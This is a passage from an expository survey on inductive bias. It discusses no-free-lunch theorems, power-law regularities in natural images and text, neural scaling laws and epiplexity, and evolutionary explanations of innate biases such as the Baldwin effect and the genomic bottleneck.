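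The example of one cheap stall in a million is consistent with this because that set contains only one kind of simple list, while Streeter's contains every list below the limit. He also proved that the theorem fails when shorter programs are more probable, a case covered later in the discussion of short programs as a universal bias.

Streeter acknowledged that he had not shown that any method beats random search on these sets, or that the methods differ on the kinds of score people use. Another reason for caution is a theorem that Droste, Jansen and Wegener published in 2002 and called "almost no free lunch". For any function a method handles well, there are many others, only slightly more complicated, on which it does very badly. One can construct them by placing a better value where the method seldom looks.

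*Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that, even on a closed set, the theorem does not cover methods that can test the same candidate twice. These include many evolutionary algorithms, which search by mutation and selection. A method that repeats tests will on average do worse than one that doesn't, but this difference has nothing to do with how well either method suits the problem.

### Continuous domains

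All these results concern finite sets of candidates. Auger and Teytaud (2010) considered a continuous range and concluded that no such theorem holds for one. In *No-Free-Lunch theorems in the continuum*, Alabert, Berti and colleagues (2015) found a gap in the proof, where Auger and Teytaud had confused the randomness of the function with that of the search method. They judged the result correct under its assumptions, but gave two exceptions that those assumptions exclude.

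All methods perform equally well in both cases. In the first, the price at every point is drawn independently from the same distribution, so knowing the price at one point doesn't help a shopper predict the price a millimetre away. In the second, the whole road has a single unknown price, so it makes no difference where she stops.

Alabert and colleagues then proved that, for random functions with finite variance, the second exception is essentially the only one if the function is "measurable", a technical condition that makes it possible to average the price over a stretch of road. In their proof, one method might start with two points close together and another with two points far apart, so if all methods tie, the prices at every pair of points must be equally correlated. But measurability makes the correlation approach 1 as two points come together, so it must be 1 for every pair, and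 the price is the same everywhere.

The free lunch in continuous domains therefore comes from a mild assumption of regularity, not from the number of candidates. The assumption is natural for physical quantities, but it excludes disorder that the finite theorem allows. The proof also requires methods to perform equally on every possible score. In 2015 it was still unknown which random functions make all methods perform equally when the only score is the lowest value found.

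### The dispute over evolution

William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, made the best-known attempt to apply the theorem outside computer science. Intelligent design is the view that living things show signs of having been made by an intelligent agent. In his book *No Free Lunch* (2002), Dembski treated evolution as a search through possible DNA sequences for ones that produce complex organisms. Häggström reconstructs the argument in three steps.

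Dembski argued first that blind search would fail. There are about 10^1,800,000,000 DNA sequences up to the length of the human genome, and Häggström estimates the chance that a random one gives a complex organism at no better than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. By the no-free-lunch theorem, evolution does no better than blind search when performance is averaged over all fitness functions, which assign a degree of fitness to each sequence. Dembski concluded that evolution could succeed only if the fitness function and the search method already suited each other, and that a designer must have matched them. He was responding to the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who had asked in 2000 where the "good" landscapes came from, meaning the fitness functions on which gradual evolution works well.

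Wolpert replied in a 2002 review, describing Dembski's treatment of the theorems in its title as "written in jello". He objected that species evolve together, so evolution is not a search of one fixed fitness function. The biologist Allen Orr similarly objected that fitness changes over time. *Criticisms of Dembski's No Free Lunch go unnoticed . . . again and again* (2011), a post on The Panda's Thumb, a blog critical of intelligent design, reports that Eric Holloway, writing on the site Uncommon Descent, took these replies as an admission that the theorem applies to the simple model.

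Häggström also found the replies unconvincing. Wolpert and Macready had proved a version of the theorem for changing functions, and he thought it easy to devise one for species that evolve together. Wolpert and Macready later found free lunches in co-evolution, but these do not settle the matter, because they arise when candidates compete to produce a champion, which species do not do.

His own objection is to the theorem's condition. If all fitness functions are equally likely, the fitness of each DNA sequence is an independent draw, so changing one letter of a healthy person's genome would be as bad as replacing the whole genome with a random one. Given the human mutation rate, he writes, nobody would be alive. Real fitness functions are clustered: similar sequences tend to have similar fitness. The objection applies equally to the more general versions of the theorem, which require a function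 and its shuffled versions to be equally likely, because shuffling the sequences would destroy the clustering.

This defeats the second step of Dembski's argument, but it does not show that evolution can produce complex organisms. A search that only moves uphill can get stuck on a low hill, even in a clustered landscape. To show that clustering is enough, biologists need evidence about how fitness varies across real sequences and how far mutation and selection can get in the time available. In *Game over for antievolutionary No Free Lunch argument* (The Panda's Thumb, 2015), a defender of the design argument accepts that the landscape may be somewhat smoother than chance would make it, and that this would help evolution. He doubts that it would help enough, but adds, "I do not have a proof of this."

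Kauffman's question about the origin of good landscapes also remains open. Häggström answers that clustering is an instance of a pattern found throughout science, in which like causes tend to have like consequences. This makes clustering unsurprising in a world like ours, but it relies on the uniformity of nature, which Hume could not justify, and does not explain why nature is uniform. Dembski answers that a designer is responsible, but he needs an argument that regular landscapes would be improbable without a designer. The theorem does not supply that argument. Regular landscapes are improbable if all landscapes are equally likely, but Dembski would have to give a reason to think they are.

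## Power laws and other regularities in natural data

Häggström's reply to Dembski relied on one kind of order, the tendency of similar DNA sequences to have similar fitness. Researchers have measured order more directly in photographs and texts. A photograph is a function that gives a brightness for each position, so the no-free-lunch theorems apply to it. If all possible pictures were equally likely, the visible pixels would not help anyone predict the hidden ones.

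### The spectrum of a photograph

A picture chosen at random from all possible pictures almost certainly looks like television static. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, compared this kind of noise with six photographs of scenes in England and Greece. He treated each picture as a sum of waves, or patterns of light and dark stripes. A wave's spatial frequency *f* is the number of stripe pairs that fit across the picture, and its power is the square of its strength. In all six photographs, power fell roughly as 1/*f*², so stripes twice as fine had about a quarter of the power.

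This puts equal energy in every octave, which is a range from one frequency to twice that frequency. Stripes can run in any direction, so the number of waves near frequency *f* grows in proportion to 2π*f*. If each has power *k*/*f*², the energy between *f*₀ and 2*f*₀ is

∫ (*k*/*f*²) · 2π*f* d*f* = 2π*k* ln 2,

which does not depend on *f*₀. Walking towards a scene or away from it shifts energy from one octave to another, so it leaves the overall balance unchanged. White noise has a flat spectrum, and each octave has four times the energy of the one below it.

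A learner can exploit the 1/*f*² spectrum of photographs. A picture 256 pixels wide has seven octaves of spatial frequency, from 1 to 128 cycles. With a 1/*f*² spectrum, each octave carries equal energy, so the four octaves below 16 cycles carry 57% of the energy, although they contain only about 1.6% of the waves. In white noise, they carry about 1.6% of the energy. A learner that gets the broad patterns right and ignores the rest therefore does fairly well on photographs and very badly on noise.

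Later measurements support the pattern. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (Batterman and Woodward, 2025) describes photographs that Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek took in a New Jersey state park and analysed in 1994. The exponent was 1.81 instead of 2, so each octave has about 14% more energy than the one below. When Ruderman and Bialek averaged the pixels in blocks of up to 32 by 32 and rescaled the results, the distribution of contrast kept the same shape. *Thermodynamics of natural images* (2008) extends this test to the 512 possible black-and-white patterns of nine neighbouring pixels, whose frequencies also stay the same when the pictures become coarser. According to *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025), the power law also holds for collections that include people, vehicles and buildings.

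Field mentions exceptions such as a field of grass and the night sky. The spectrum also leaves out most of what people see in a picture. Shifting every wave by a random distance leaves the spectrum unchanged but turns the photograph into something like a bank of clouds. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) reports exponents of 2.0 ± 0.1 for fifteen patches of a photograph of the Okavango Delta in Botswana, and notes that the spectrum hardly reflects the differences in their content.

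Field used two artificial pictures to show that the best way to describe an image depends on which images are likely. The first has bright dots at 1% of its positions, so a short list of pixels describes it, but a list of waves needs almost every wave. The second is a sum of ten waves, so a list of waves needs only ten of a possible 65,536 entries, while a list of pixels needs most of them. For his photographs, the best description used small patches of stripes, each covering a limited area and about one octave of frequency, rather than pixels or waves.

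### Zipf's law

The American linguist George Kingsley Zipf popularised a similar regularity in language in the 1930s and 1940s. If one ranks the words of a long text from commonest to rarest, the frequency of the word at rank *r* is roughly proportional to 1/*r*. For a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the shares must add up to one, so each is 1/*r* divided by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50,000 ≈ 11.4.

The most common word therefore makes up about 9% of the text, the second most common about 4.4%, and the hundred most common together about 46%. If all words were equally common, any hundred of them would make up 0.2%. The rarest word appears once in 570,000 words.

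A learner that knows only these frequencies can guess the next word correctly 9% of the time, compared with 0.002% if all words were equally common. It can also compress the text by giving common words shorter codes, which reduces the average from 15.6 bits per word to about 10.9. But Zipf's law describes only how often words occur, so it would still hold if all the words of a novel were shuffled, even though the grammar and the story would be lost.

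The two regularities have the same mathematical form. The number of waves with a frequency below *f* grows as *f*², so a wave's rank *r* is proportional to *f*². Power that falls as 1/*f*² therefore falls as 1/*r*, as word frequency does.

The psychologist George Miller pointed out in 1957 that random typing gives nearly the same curve. If someone hits 26 letter keys and the space bar with equal probability, each extra letter makes a particular word 27 times rarer, but there are 26 times as many words of that length. Frequency therefore falls in steps that follow roughly 1/*r*^1.01. Nobody can predict the next keystroke better than chance, so the curve comes entirely from cutting the text at the spaces.

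Miller's argument shows that Zipf's law is weak evidence of order in language, but other measurements show that English has order that random typing lacks. In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated from people's guesses at the next letter that each letter of English carries about 0.6 to 1.3 bits of information once the reader has seen the previous hundred or so characters. Random typing carries 4.75 bits per keystroke.

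### Power laws that fail statistical tests

Researchers have reported power laws for many other quantities, often because the data looked like a straight line on logarithmic axes. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, showed how misleading this method can be. They generated 10,000 numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5 and fitted a straight line to the histogram. The fitted exponent was between 1.2 and 1.5, depending on the type of data and the width of the bars.

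They then tested 24 real data sets that other researchers had thought followed power laws. For each one, they fitted a power law above some minimum value and measured the gap between the curve and the data. They then generated many artificial data sets from the fitted law, and rejected the power law if at most 10% of these had a gap as large. Seven data sets failed, including the sizes of wildfires, the intensities of Californian earthquakes and the wealth of the richest Americans. The other seventeen passed, including the word counts of *Moby Dick*.

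Passing a statistical test for a power law is not strong evidence that data follow one. In trials with artificial data, samples of about a hundred numbers from quite different distributions also passed. Data that fail the test can still have structure that is useful to a learner, such as the very unequal sizes of wildfires, which do not follow an exact power law. The exact form matters more to someone who extrapolates to rare events far outside the data.

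### Order in the world and order in the sample

These regularities might come from the way people gather data. Field avoided scenes with buildings and roads, and acknowledged that his six scenes might be a biased sample. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* warns that biased collection can produce an apparent power law when the underlying process does not follow one. Clauset and colleagues note that some of their own data sets, such as those on citations and the Internet, may be biased samples.

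Photographers' taste is unlikely to explain the power-law spectra of images, because images from a range of sources have them. *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012) reports that even mammograms do, usually with steeper slopes. X-rays pass through tissue, whereas in a photograph near objects hide far ones, so the similarity does not come from one way of forming an image. The viewer's position does contribute in photographs. Ruderman traced the scaling to the range of objects' apparent sizes, which depend on their distances as well as their real sizes. Other researchers attribute it to the way objects hide one another.

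The format of the data matters too. Suppose a camera scrambled its pixels in the same way for every picture. No information would be lost, but neighbouring pixels would no longer be similar, and the spectrum would be nearly flat. A learner that relied on neighbouring pixels being similar would fail. Much of the original arrangement could still be recovered by a learner that worked out from many pictures which pixels vary together. The relations between pixels come from the scene, and the camera's layout makes them easy to find.

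### From pixels to labels

Order within images does not by itself explain how a learner can tell cats from dogs. Schaffer's theorem holds for any distribution of inputs, so it applies even to perfectly ordinary photographs if someone labels them by tossing a coin. Batterman and Woodward point out that neural networks can memorise such random labels, but that they then do no better than chance on new pictures. The same networks do well with real labels, so the labels must be related to the images in a way that suits the networks. (Trained networks can even compress the labels of common data sets, as the section on their simplicity bias explains.)

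The philosophers of science Batterman and Woodward propose that the relation lies in higher-order correlations, which involve three or more pixels at once. Correlations between two pixels help show whether both belong to the same object, because brightness varies little within an object and jumps at its edge. Batterman and Woodward argue that these two-pixel correlations are not enough to identify the object.

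Suppose one class contains all three-pixel black-and-white patterns with an even number of white pixels, and another contains all those with an odd number. If the patterns within each class are equally likely, any two pixels are equally likely to show each of the four combinations of black and white, whichever class they come from. Statistics of single pixels or pairs therefore cannot separate the classes, although all three pixels together separate them perfectly.

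Batterman and Woodward give several kinds of evidence that networks use such correlations. With the mathematician Stephan Wojtowytsch, they plotted how often two pixels a given distance apart were both white in black-and-white images of handwritten digits, and how often a third pixel at a fixed offset was white as well. Sevens and fours differed more clearly in the plots for triples than in the plots for pairs. They also cite experiments by Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, who made altered copies of a standard image collection. The copies kept the collection's averages and pair correlations, and successive copies kept more of its higher-order statistics. The results suggested that networks learn the averages first, then the pair correlations, and then the higher-order statistics.

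The power law itself is weaker evidence for this proposal than the unusually common extreme contrasts that Ruderman and Bialek measured. Noam Levi and Yaron Oz found similar power laws in the pair correlations of several image collections, but also in artificial data that they built from pair correlations alone. Such artificial data lack this excess of extreme contrasts. Correlations of every order together describe almost any distribution, so the claim that networks use them explains the networks' success only if it also specifies which correlations matter and why networks learn them easily.

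Results on tabular data support the broader claim that a learner's success depends on how well it suits the data. The columns of a spreadsheet have no natural neighbours, and their values need not vary smoothly. Batterman and Woodward report that neural networks do considerably worse on such data than on images, and that methods based on decision trees outperform them there. They conclude that no single ranking of hypotheses suits every kind of data, and that a preference for simplicity works only when it reflects facts about the domain.

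### How unequal frequencies produce scaling laws

Neural scaling laws describe how a network's error falls as its size and its training data grow. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use the common form

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + (*N*/*N*₀)^−α + (*D*/*D*₀)^−β,

where *L* is the average prediction error, *N* the number of adjustable parameters and *D* the amount of data. *E* is the error that remains however large both become. The other constants depend on the data set. Several researchers have tried to derive such curves from power laws in the data.

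Suppose a learner that only memorises must learn a fact about each of 50,000 words, such as its translation, and does so the first time it meets the word. The table gives the chance that the next word is new to it.

| Words read | Frequencies follow Zipf's law | All words equally common |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 57% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 50,000 | 17% | 37% |
| 500,000 | 2% | less than 0.01% |

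Unequal frequencies give the learner a fast start and then a long series of smaller gains, as it waits for rare words to appear.

Frequencies that fall faster than 1/*r* turn this slow improvement into a power law. Marcus Hutter analysed a model of this kind in 2021. Let the item at rank *r* have a frequency proportional to 1/*r*^(1+*a*), with *a* above zero and no limit on the number of items. After *n* examples, the learner has probably met the items with frequencies above 1/*n*, which are those up to a rank of about *n*^(1/(1+*a*)). The remaining items have a total frequency proportional to that rank raised to the power −*a*, so

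error ∝ *n*^(−*a*/(1+*a*)).

If *a* = 1, the error falls as 1/√*n*, and a hundred times as much data cuts it to a tenth. The learner in this model never generalises from one item to another, so a smooth scaling law is not in itself a sign of generalisation.

Finzi and colleagues describe 2025 work by Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy that measures a data set's complexity by the size of the smallest model that predicts it almost as well as possible, and shows how this complexity gives rise to scaling laws. A simplified calculation shows why it might. Suppose the best model of size *k* has an error of *k*^−*a* because it misses some structure, and learning its details from *n* examples adds an error of *k*/*n*. The total error is lowest when *k* is proportional to *n*^(1/(1+*a*)), and it then falls as *n*^(−*a*/(1+*a*)), the same rate as for the memorising learner.

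Two different mechanisms give the same curve, so a measured scaling law is not enough to identify which one produced it. To test such an explanation, researchers need to measure the exponent in the data separately and check whether it predicts the exponent of the learning curve. Finzi and colleagues do note that scaling exponents depend only weakly on the details of the network and its training, as one would expect if the data largely determined them.

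### Structure that a limited learner can find

Neither randomness nor Kolmogorov complexity measures how much there is to learn from data. A record of coin tosses has high complexity but nothing to learn, while a game such as chess has short rules and a great deal to learn. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes the learner's limited computing power into account. For a source of data *X* and a time limit *T*, they consider every program *P* that can assign probabilities to the data within the limit, and choose the one that minimises

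|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity of the data and the second is its time-bounded entropy. Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign equal probability to all outcomes. A repeating pattern has low entropy and low epiplexity.

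The time limit matters for the output of a cryptographic pseudorandom number generator. A short program produces the output from a short seed, so the output has low Kolmogorov complexity. But if such generators are secure, no fast program can find the pattern without the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that for a learner with limited time, the output has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity.

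They illustrate the measure with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. The models quickly learned to predict rule 15 perfectly but made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54, they improved slowly and kept improving with more computation, which indicates high epiplexity. All three rules are equally short, so a simple law does not guarantee data that a limited learner can predict.

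To estimate epiplexity in practice, one can plot a network's error during training and take the area between the curve and its final level. For the scaling law above, with ample computing power and *D* items of data, this area is

∫₀ᴰ [(*t*/*D*₀)^−β − (*D*/*D*₀)^−β] d*t* = (β/(1 − β)) · *D*₀^β · *D*^(1−β).

If β is 0.3, ten times as much data contains about five times as much structure. Using a more rigorous estimate based on a second network, Finzi and colleagues found the most epiplexity in web text, less in records of chess games, and the least in a collection of small images. More than 99% of the information in the images, mostly the exact values of pixels, was random to the networks. So images can be far from uniform and still consist largely of detail that a network can't predict.

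The order in which data is presented also affects its epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with the position first. The position-first format is harder to predict because the network must work out how the game could have reached that position. This format had higher epiplexity, and the networks trained on it were better at judging which side was ahead after further training. The two groups did about equally well on chess puzzles.

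Epiplexity measures how much structure data has, not how useful that structure is, as Finzi and colleagues stress. The 50,000 unrelated translations in the earlier example would count as structure because a good program has to store them, even though none helps with the others. The estimates also depend on neural networks, which have their own biases. A high score therefore shows that a network can find structure in the data, but a learner with a different bias might rank the same data sets differently.

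## Evolution as a source of inductive biases

People and animals seem to be born with biases that suit the regularities around them, and natural selection is the usual explanation. W. V. Quine gave the best-known version of this explanation in his essay "Natural Kinds" (1969). He began by arguing that every learner needs some innate sense of which things are alike. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. If all stimuli seemed equally alike to it, as all objects are in Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem, it could not learn a habit from the reward.

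An innate sense of similarity could have led to bad predictions, so its success needs explaining. Quine's explanation was that creatures whose expectations keep proving false "have a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind". He did not think selection had made this sense accurate about everything. Colour dominates it because colour helps people find food, although it matters little in physics. In a passage reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he adds that people revise their standards of similarity as they mature, and that science moves still further from the innate ones.

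The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz had made a similar argument in 1941, in *Kant's Doctrine of the A Priori in the Light of Contemporary Biology*. Immanuel Kant held that ideas such as space, time and causality do not come from experience, because people need them to have any experience at all. Lorenz agreed that these ideas precede an individual's experience, but argued that the species had acquired them through selection. He compared them to the fins of a fish, which suit the water before the fish hatches. Hume had already hinted at a biological role for the idea of cause. According to *Skepticism Concerning Causality* (Scarfe, 2012), Hume thought that experience does not justify this idea but that people cannot survive without it.

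The American psychologist Donald Campbell developed this approach in his essay "Evolutionary Epistemology" (1974). He described every gain in knowledge, from a microbe's movements to science, as the result of blind variation and selective retention. An animal with eyes can detect a cliff without falling off it, so vision replaces a more dangerous kind of trial and error. But vision itself came from earlier trial and error, in which animals with less reliable eyes left fewer offspring. On Campbell's view, every such shortcut depends on what blind trials have already found, so it can fail when conditions change.

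### Survival on the fourth day

Selection can explain why inherited biases suited past conditions, but it does not guarantee that they will suit future ones. If Goodman's time *t* is tomorrow, an animal born to expect emeralds to be grue has so far done exactly as well as one born to expect them to be green, so selection could not yet have removed the grue bias.

Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point with a toy model based on their 19-number example. Each creature in an infinite population computes some function from the numbers 0–18 to the same range. Every day, all the creatures receive the same number, and only those that return it unchanged survive. The numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If all functions are equally common at the start, one creature in 6,859 survives all three days. When a new number comes on the fourth day, one in 19 of these survivors returns it correctly,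 which is no better than chance. The arithmetic is the same as for a Bayesian learner whose prior is the initial population.

A small change to the first population makes a large difference. In the table, the second and third populations each have an extra group that makes up one creature in a thousand, and all functions are equally common among the rest. The function *f*₁ is the identity, and *f*₂ is the cubic that agrees with it only at 4, 8 and 11.

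| First population | Survival rate on day four |
|---|---|
| All functions equally common | 5.3% |
| One extra creature in a thousand computes *f*₁ | 88% |
| One extra creature in a thousand computes *f*₂ | 0.7% |

After three days, the extra group makes up 87% of the survivors in both cases. Selection has therefore strengthened an initial bias, whether or not that bias suits the fourth day. Success on new inputs requires starting frequencies that are unequal and that favour the right functions.

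The survivors would do perfectly if the fourth day repeated an earlier number. Much of an animal's life may be closer to this case. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, notes that animals face the same few problems again and again, such as feeding and fleeing, with perhaps only minor changes. But no two predators look exactly alike, so treating a new one as a repetition already requires a sense of similarity. Explaining that sense by still earlier selection raises the same problem again, a regress covered in the section on attempts to justify a bias.

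### The bias in random mutation

Ebtekar and colleagues reply that no realistic first population would contain all functions in equal proportions. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, perhaps even before life began, so functions that simple circuits can compute would have been more common than others.

Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, provide evidence that mutation has a bias of this kind. They compare it to monkeys typing at random. On a keyboard with *M* keys, a monkey has a chance of 1/*M*¹⁰⁰⁰ of typing a particular string of 1,000 digits. If a computer runs whatever the monkey types, the 21 characters of a command to print "01" 500 times are enough to produce one such string, and the chance of typing them is 1/*M*²¹. Development similarly turns genes into bodies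 by following instructions, so random changes to genes should produce forms with short descriptions far more often than others. The theory behind this gives an upper limit on the probability of a form *p*,

P(*p*) ≤ 2^(−*a*K̃(*p*) − *b*),

where K̃(*p*) is an estimate of its Kolmogorov complexity and the constants *a* and *b* depend on the system.

Johnston and colleagues tested the idea with simulated square tiles that stick together to form larger shapes. Each genome specified which sides of which tiles would stick. Shapes of 16 tiles had the highest fitness, and all 13,079,255 of them were equally fit. Only 17 of them have the two highest degrees of symmetry. If every shape had been equally likely, these 17 would have made up about one outcome in 770,000, but they made up about 30%. They had no selective advantage over the other 16-tile shapes, and evolved so often because mutation produced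 them more often.

Natural molecules show a similar pattern. Johnston and colleagues analysed 34,287 protein complexes and found that those with six parts are far more symmetric than the full range of possible six-part complexes. RNA molecules 30 letters long can fold into about three million shapes, but only 17,603 appear in a database of natural RNA. How often a shape appears in the database has a correlation of 0.71 with how often it appears among random sequences. In a 156-parameter model of the chemistry that controls cell division in yeast, random parameter values mostly gave simple patterns over time, and the pattern found in real yeast was the simplest of all.

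This is good evidence that variation in molecules is far from uniform, but the evidence for brains and behaviour is much weaker. Johnston and colleagues expect less bias in traits that depend on many genes. Critics pointed out that asymmetry can be useful in a brain. *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf* (2022) agrees, and proposes testing two predictions, that early forms should be simpler than later ones and that random mutations should tend to simplify. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports the same bias in "biomorphs", branching figures Richard Dawkins designed as a simple model of development, but predicts that clear evidence from real development will be harder to find.

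A simple body is also not the same as a simple expectation about the world. Even if mutation does tend to produce brains that compute simple functions, this helps only if the environment rewards those functions. In the toy model it does, because Ebtekar and colleagues chose the identity function as the target. (Neural networks with random weights show a similar preference for simple outputs, as the section on their simplicity bias explains.)

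### How learning can guide evolution

Random mutation and selection work poorly when a trait is useless until it is complete. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated how learning can help such traits evolve even when animals don't inherit what their parents learned. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed the idea in 1896, and biologists call it the Baldwin effect.

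Each simulated organism has 20 possible neural connections, and only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) arrangements is useful. Each connection has a gene that fixes it correctly, fixes it wrongly or leaves it as a switch. On every trial, the organism sets its switches at random, and it stops if it finds the useful arrangement. There are 1,000 organisms with 1,000 trials each, and at the start half the genes are switches, a quarter are correct and a quarter are wrong (Houghton, 2024, *Cooperation as well as learning*). Organisms that succeed earlier are more likely to become parents.

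Without switches, an organism with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none. With switches, getting closer pays. According to Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, an organism that succeeds on trial *g* has a fitness of

1 + 19(1 − *g*/1000),

while one that never succeeds has a fitness of 1, and one born with the right arrangement has a fitness of 20. An organism with eight switches and no wrong connections needs 256 trials on average, which gives a fitness of about 15. With five switches it needs 32 trials, and its fitness rises to about 19.4. Selection therefore favours genes that reduce the number of switches. Houghton reports that the wrong genes disappear within about 20 generations.

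This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem for search. In the first generation, each connection has an even chance of being right on any trial, so a trial has one chance in 2²⁰ of success, the same as a blind guess. Together, the organisms make up to a million such guesses. Learning reduces the number of organisms needed, because each can test many arrangements in its lifetime, but it does not make the first success more likely on any given guess. Learning also helps because an organism's success shows that its fixed genes are correct.

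Many readers overestimated what the original simulation showed. About 45% of the genes were still switches when the population settled down, because an organism with only a few switches learns so quickly that selection hardly favours removing them. Fontanari and Santos therefore argue that Hinton and Nowlan showed only that selection favours the ability to learn. When Fontanari and Santos ran the simulation until all organisms were genetically identical, the correct arrangement became fully innate in 16.7% of runs. They estimate that without learning this would happen about once in ten million runs.

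Hinton and Nowlan acknowledged that their example was extreme, and that the effect matters little if evolution can already improve a trait step by step. The correct arrangement of connections also never changes in their example. If it did, organisms with innate connections would fail, while those with switches could still adapt. How much of a bias should become innate therefore depends on how stable the environment is.

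### The genomic bottleneck

There is also a limit on how much innate knowledge a genome can hold. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, or about six billion bits in all. Zador estimates that a human brain has 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Naming the target of one connection takes log₂10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, so a complete list would take

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

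about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. Even a single bit per connection would be far too much. The tiny worm *C. elegans* has no such problem. It has 302 neurons, and a table of all possible connections between them takes about 90,000 bits, while its genome holds about 200 million.

Zador calls this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck". A large genome can't list a large brain's connections, but it can contain rules for making them, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours". Only a tiny fraction of possible brains have such short descriptions, by the same counting argument that shows most strings are incompressible. Zador suggests the bottleneck may prevent a species from fitting its past too closely, because general rules are more likely than detailed ones to work in new circumstances. He notes that some animals have much larger genomes than humans, including a lungfish whose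 genome is 40 times as large, so a small genome might be an advantage.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on artificial neural networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. They used a small "genomic" network to generate all the connections of a larger one. The small network receives the labels of two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly on a task, trained the small one to reproduce its connections, rebuilt the large one from the small one, and repeated the cycle.

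The large network for recognising handwritten digits had 636,010 parameters and reached 98% accuracy with ordinary training. A genomic network with 1,973 parameters generated a version of it that was 94% accurate before any further training, and a genomic network with 613 parameters generated one that was 79% accurate. On a collection of small colour photographs, 92-fold compression gave 76% accuracy before further training, compared with 89% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing.

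The results for new tasks were mixed. Networks that inherited their connections from the digit task learned to recognise clothing more slowly than networks that started at random. Inheriting connections from the photograph task helped with pictures of house numbers, and the compressed version worked as well as a copy of all the original connections. When networks inherited only the first two layers, the compressed version led to faster learning than a direct copy. Inheriting only the last two layers made learning slower than a random start. The early layers seem to have captured features common to many pictures, and the late layers the categories of the original task.

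In another experiment, a simulated cheetah learned to run. Without compression, it often tumbled on its head or slid on its back, but with 4.9-fold compression it ran conventionally. When gravity increased by half, the compressed network adapted much faster than the uncompressed one. This supports Zador's suggestion, although the new task still involved running. Compression also improved networks' initial performance on the photographs, but didn't make them learn any faster afterwards. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that their method is unlike Darwinian evolution, because what a network learns changes its genome directly.

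Other experiments also suggest that the benefit depends on the kind of compression and the task. Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, limited the number of rules a network could use to change its own connections. They hoped this would help the network cope better with new environments, but it performed poorly. Lachi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*, let the genome specify only the probable strength of connections between cell types. This worked better than exact rules at high compression and worse at low compression. It also produced individuals that differed in how well they could control a simulated body with longer legs, so some might survive a change that others would not.

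Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, used a small network to generate the connections between the modules of a larger one that performed memory tasks. Training these connections directly required many more parameters as the tasks became harder, while the small network hardly had to grow. When the modules were small, the generated connections also withstood random damage better. These experiments tested efficiency and robustness on tasks the networks had trained for, so they do not show that the bottleneck produces biases that suit unfamiliar problems.

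### Useful perception and true perception

Quine's argument requires only that our innate sense of similarity be useful, not that it reflect the world as it is. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman has argued that selection generally favours useful perception over accurate perception. He compares what people see to the icons on a computer screen, which help users by hiding the circuits underneath.

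Suppose an animal can sort water holes into only two kinds, and that the holes' depths range from 1 to 8. Holes of middling depth are best for drinking, so the payoffs from shallowest to deepest are 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. An animal that sees holes as "shallow" or "deep" gets an average of 2.5 from each kind, so its perception does not help it choose. An animal that sees them as "middling" or "extreme" averages 3.5 from the first kind and 1.5 from the second, so it can choose better holes even though it can't tell the shallowest from the deepest.

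Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues generalised this in "Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception" (2021). They compared a strategy that estimates the most probable state of the world with one that goes directly by expected payoff. Over all possible payoff functions and priors, they proved that the second strategy does strictly better with a probability of at least

(|*X*| − 3)/(|*X*| − 1),

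where |*X*| is the number of different perceptions the animal can have. The probability is at least 78% for ten perceptions and 99.8% for a thousand.

The phrase "over all possible payoff functions" is open to the same objection as the uniform average in the no-free-lunch theorems, since real payoffs are not a random selection from the possible ones. The theorem also does not give the size of the advantage. Its truth strategy is weak because it acts on only the most probable state. An animal that kept the probabilities of all the states and weighted the payoffs by them would make exactly the same choices as the payoff strategy.

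A further reply is that animals use the same perceptions for many purposes. If the animal at the water holes also needs to wade across them, shallow water is best for that. "Middling" and "extreme" holes have the same average depth, so telling them apart doesn't help it wade, but telling "shallow" from "deep" does. Berke and colleagues (2022) simulated the evolution of perception in creatures whose goals varied, and found that accurate perception became more advantageous as the number of goals grew. The philosopher Manolo Martínez similarly argued in 2019 that Hoffman's conclusion holds for animals that respond to single cues, but not for those that must combine several sources of information to work out what is useful.

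If these replies are right, accurate perception is more likely in animals with varied lives than in specialists. A tick finds its hosts largely by warmth and the smell of butyric acid in sweat, and it can do well without an accurate picture of a mammal.

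## Core knowledge as a set of universal priors

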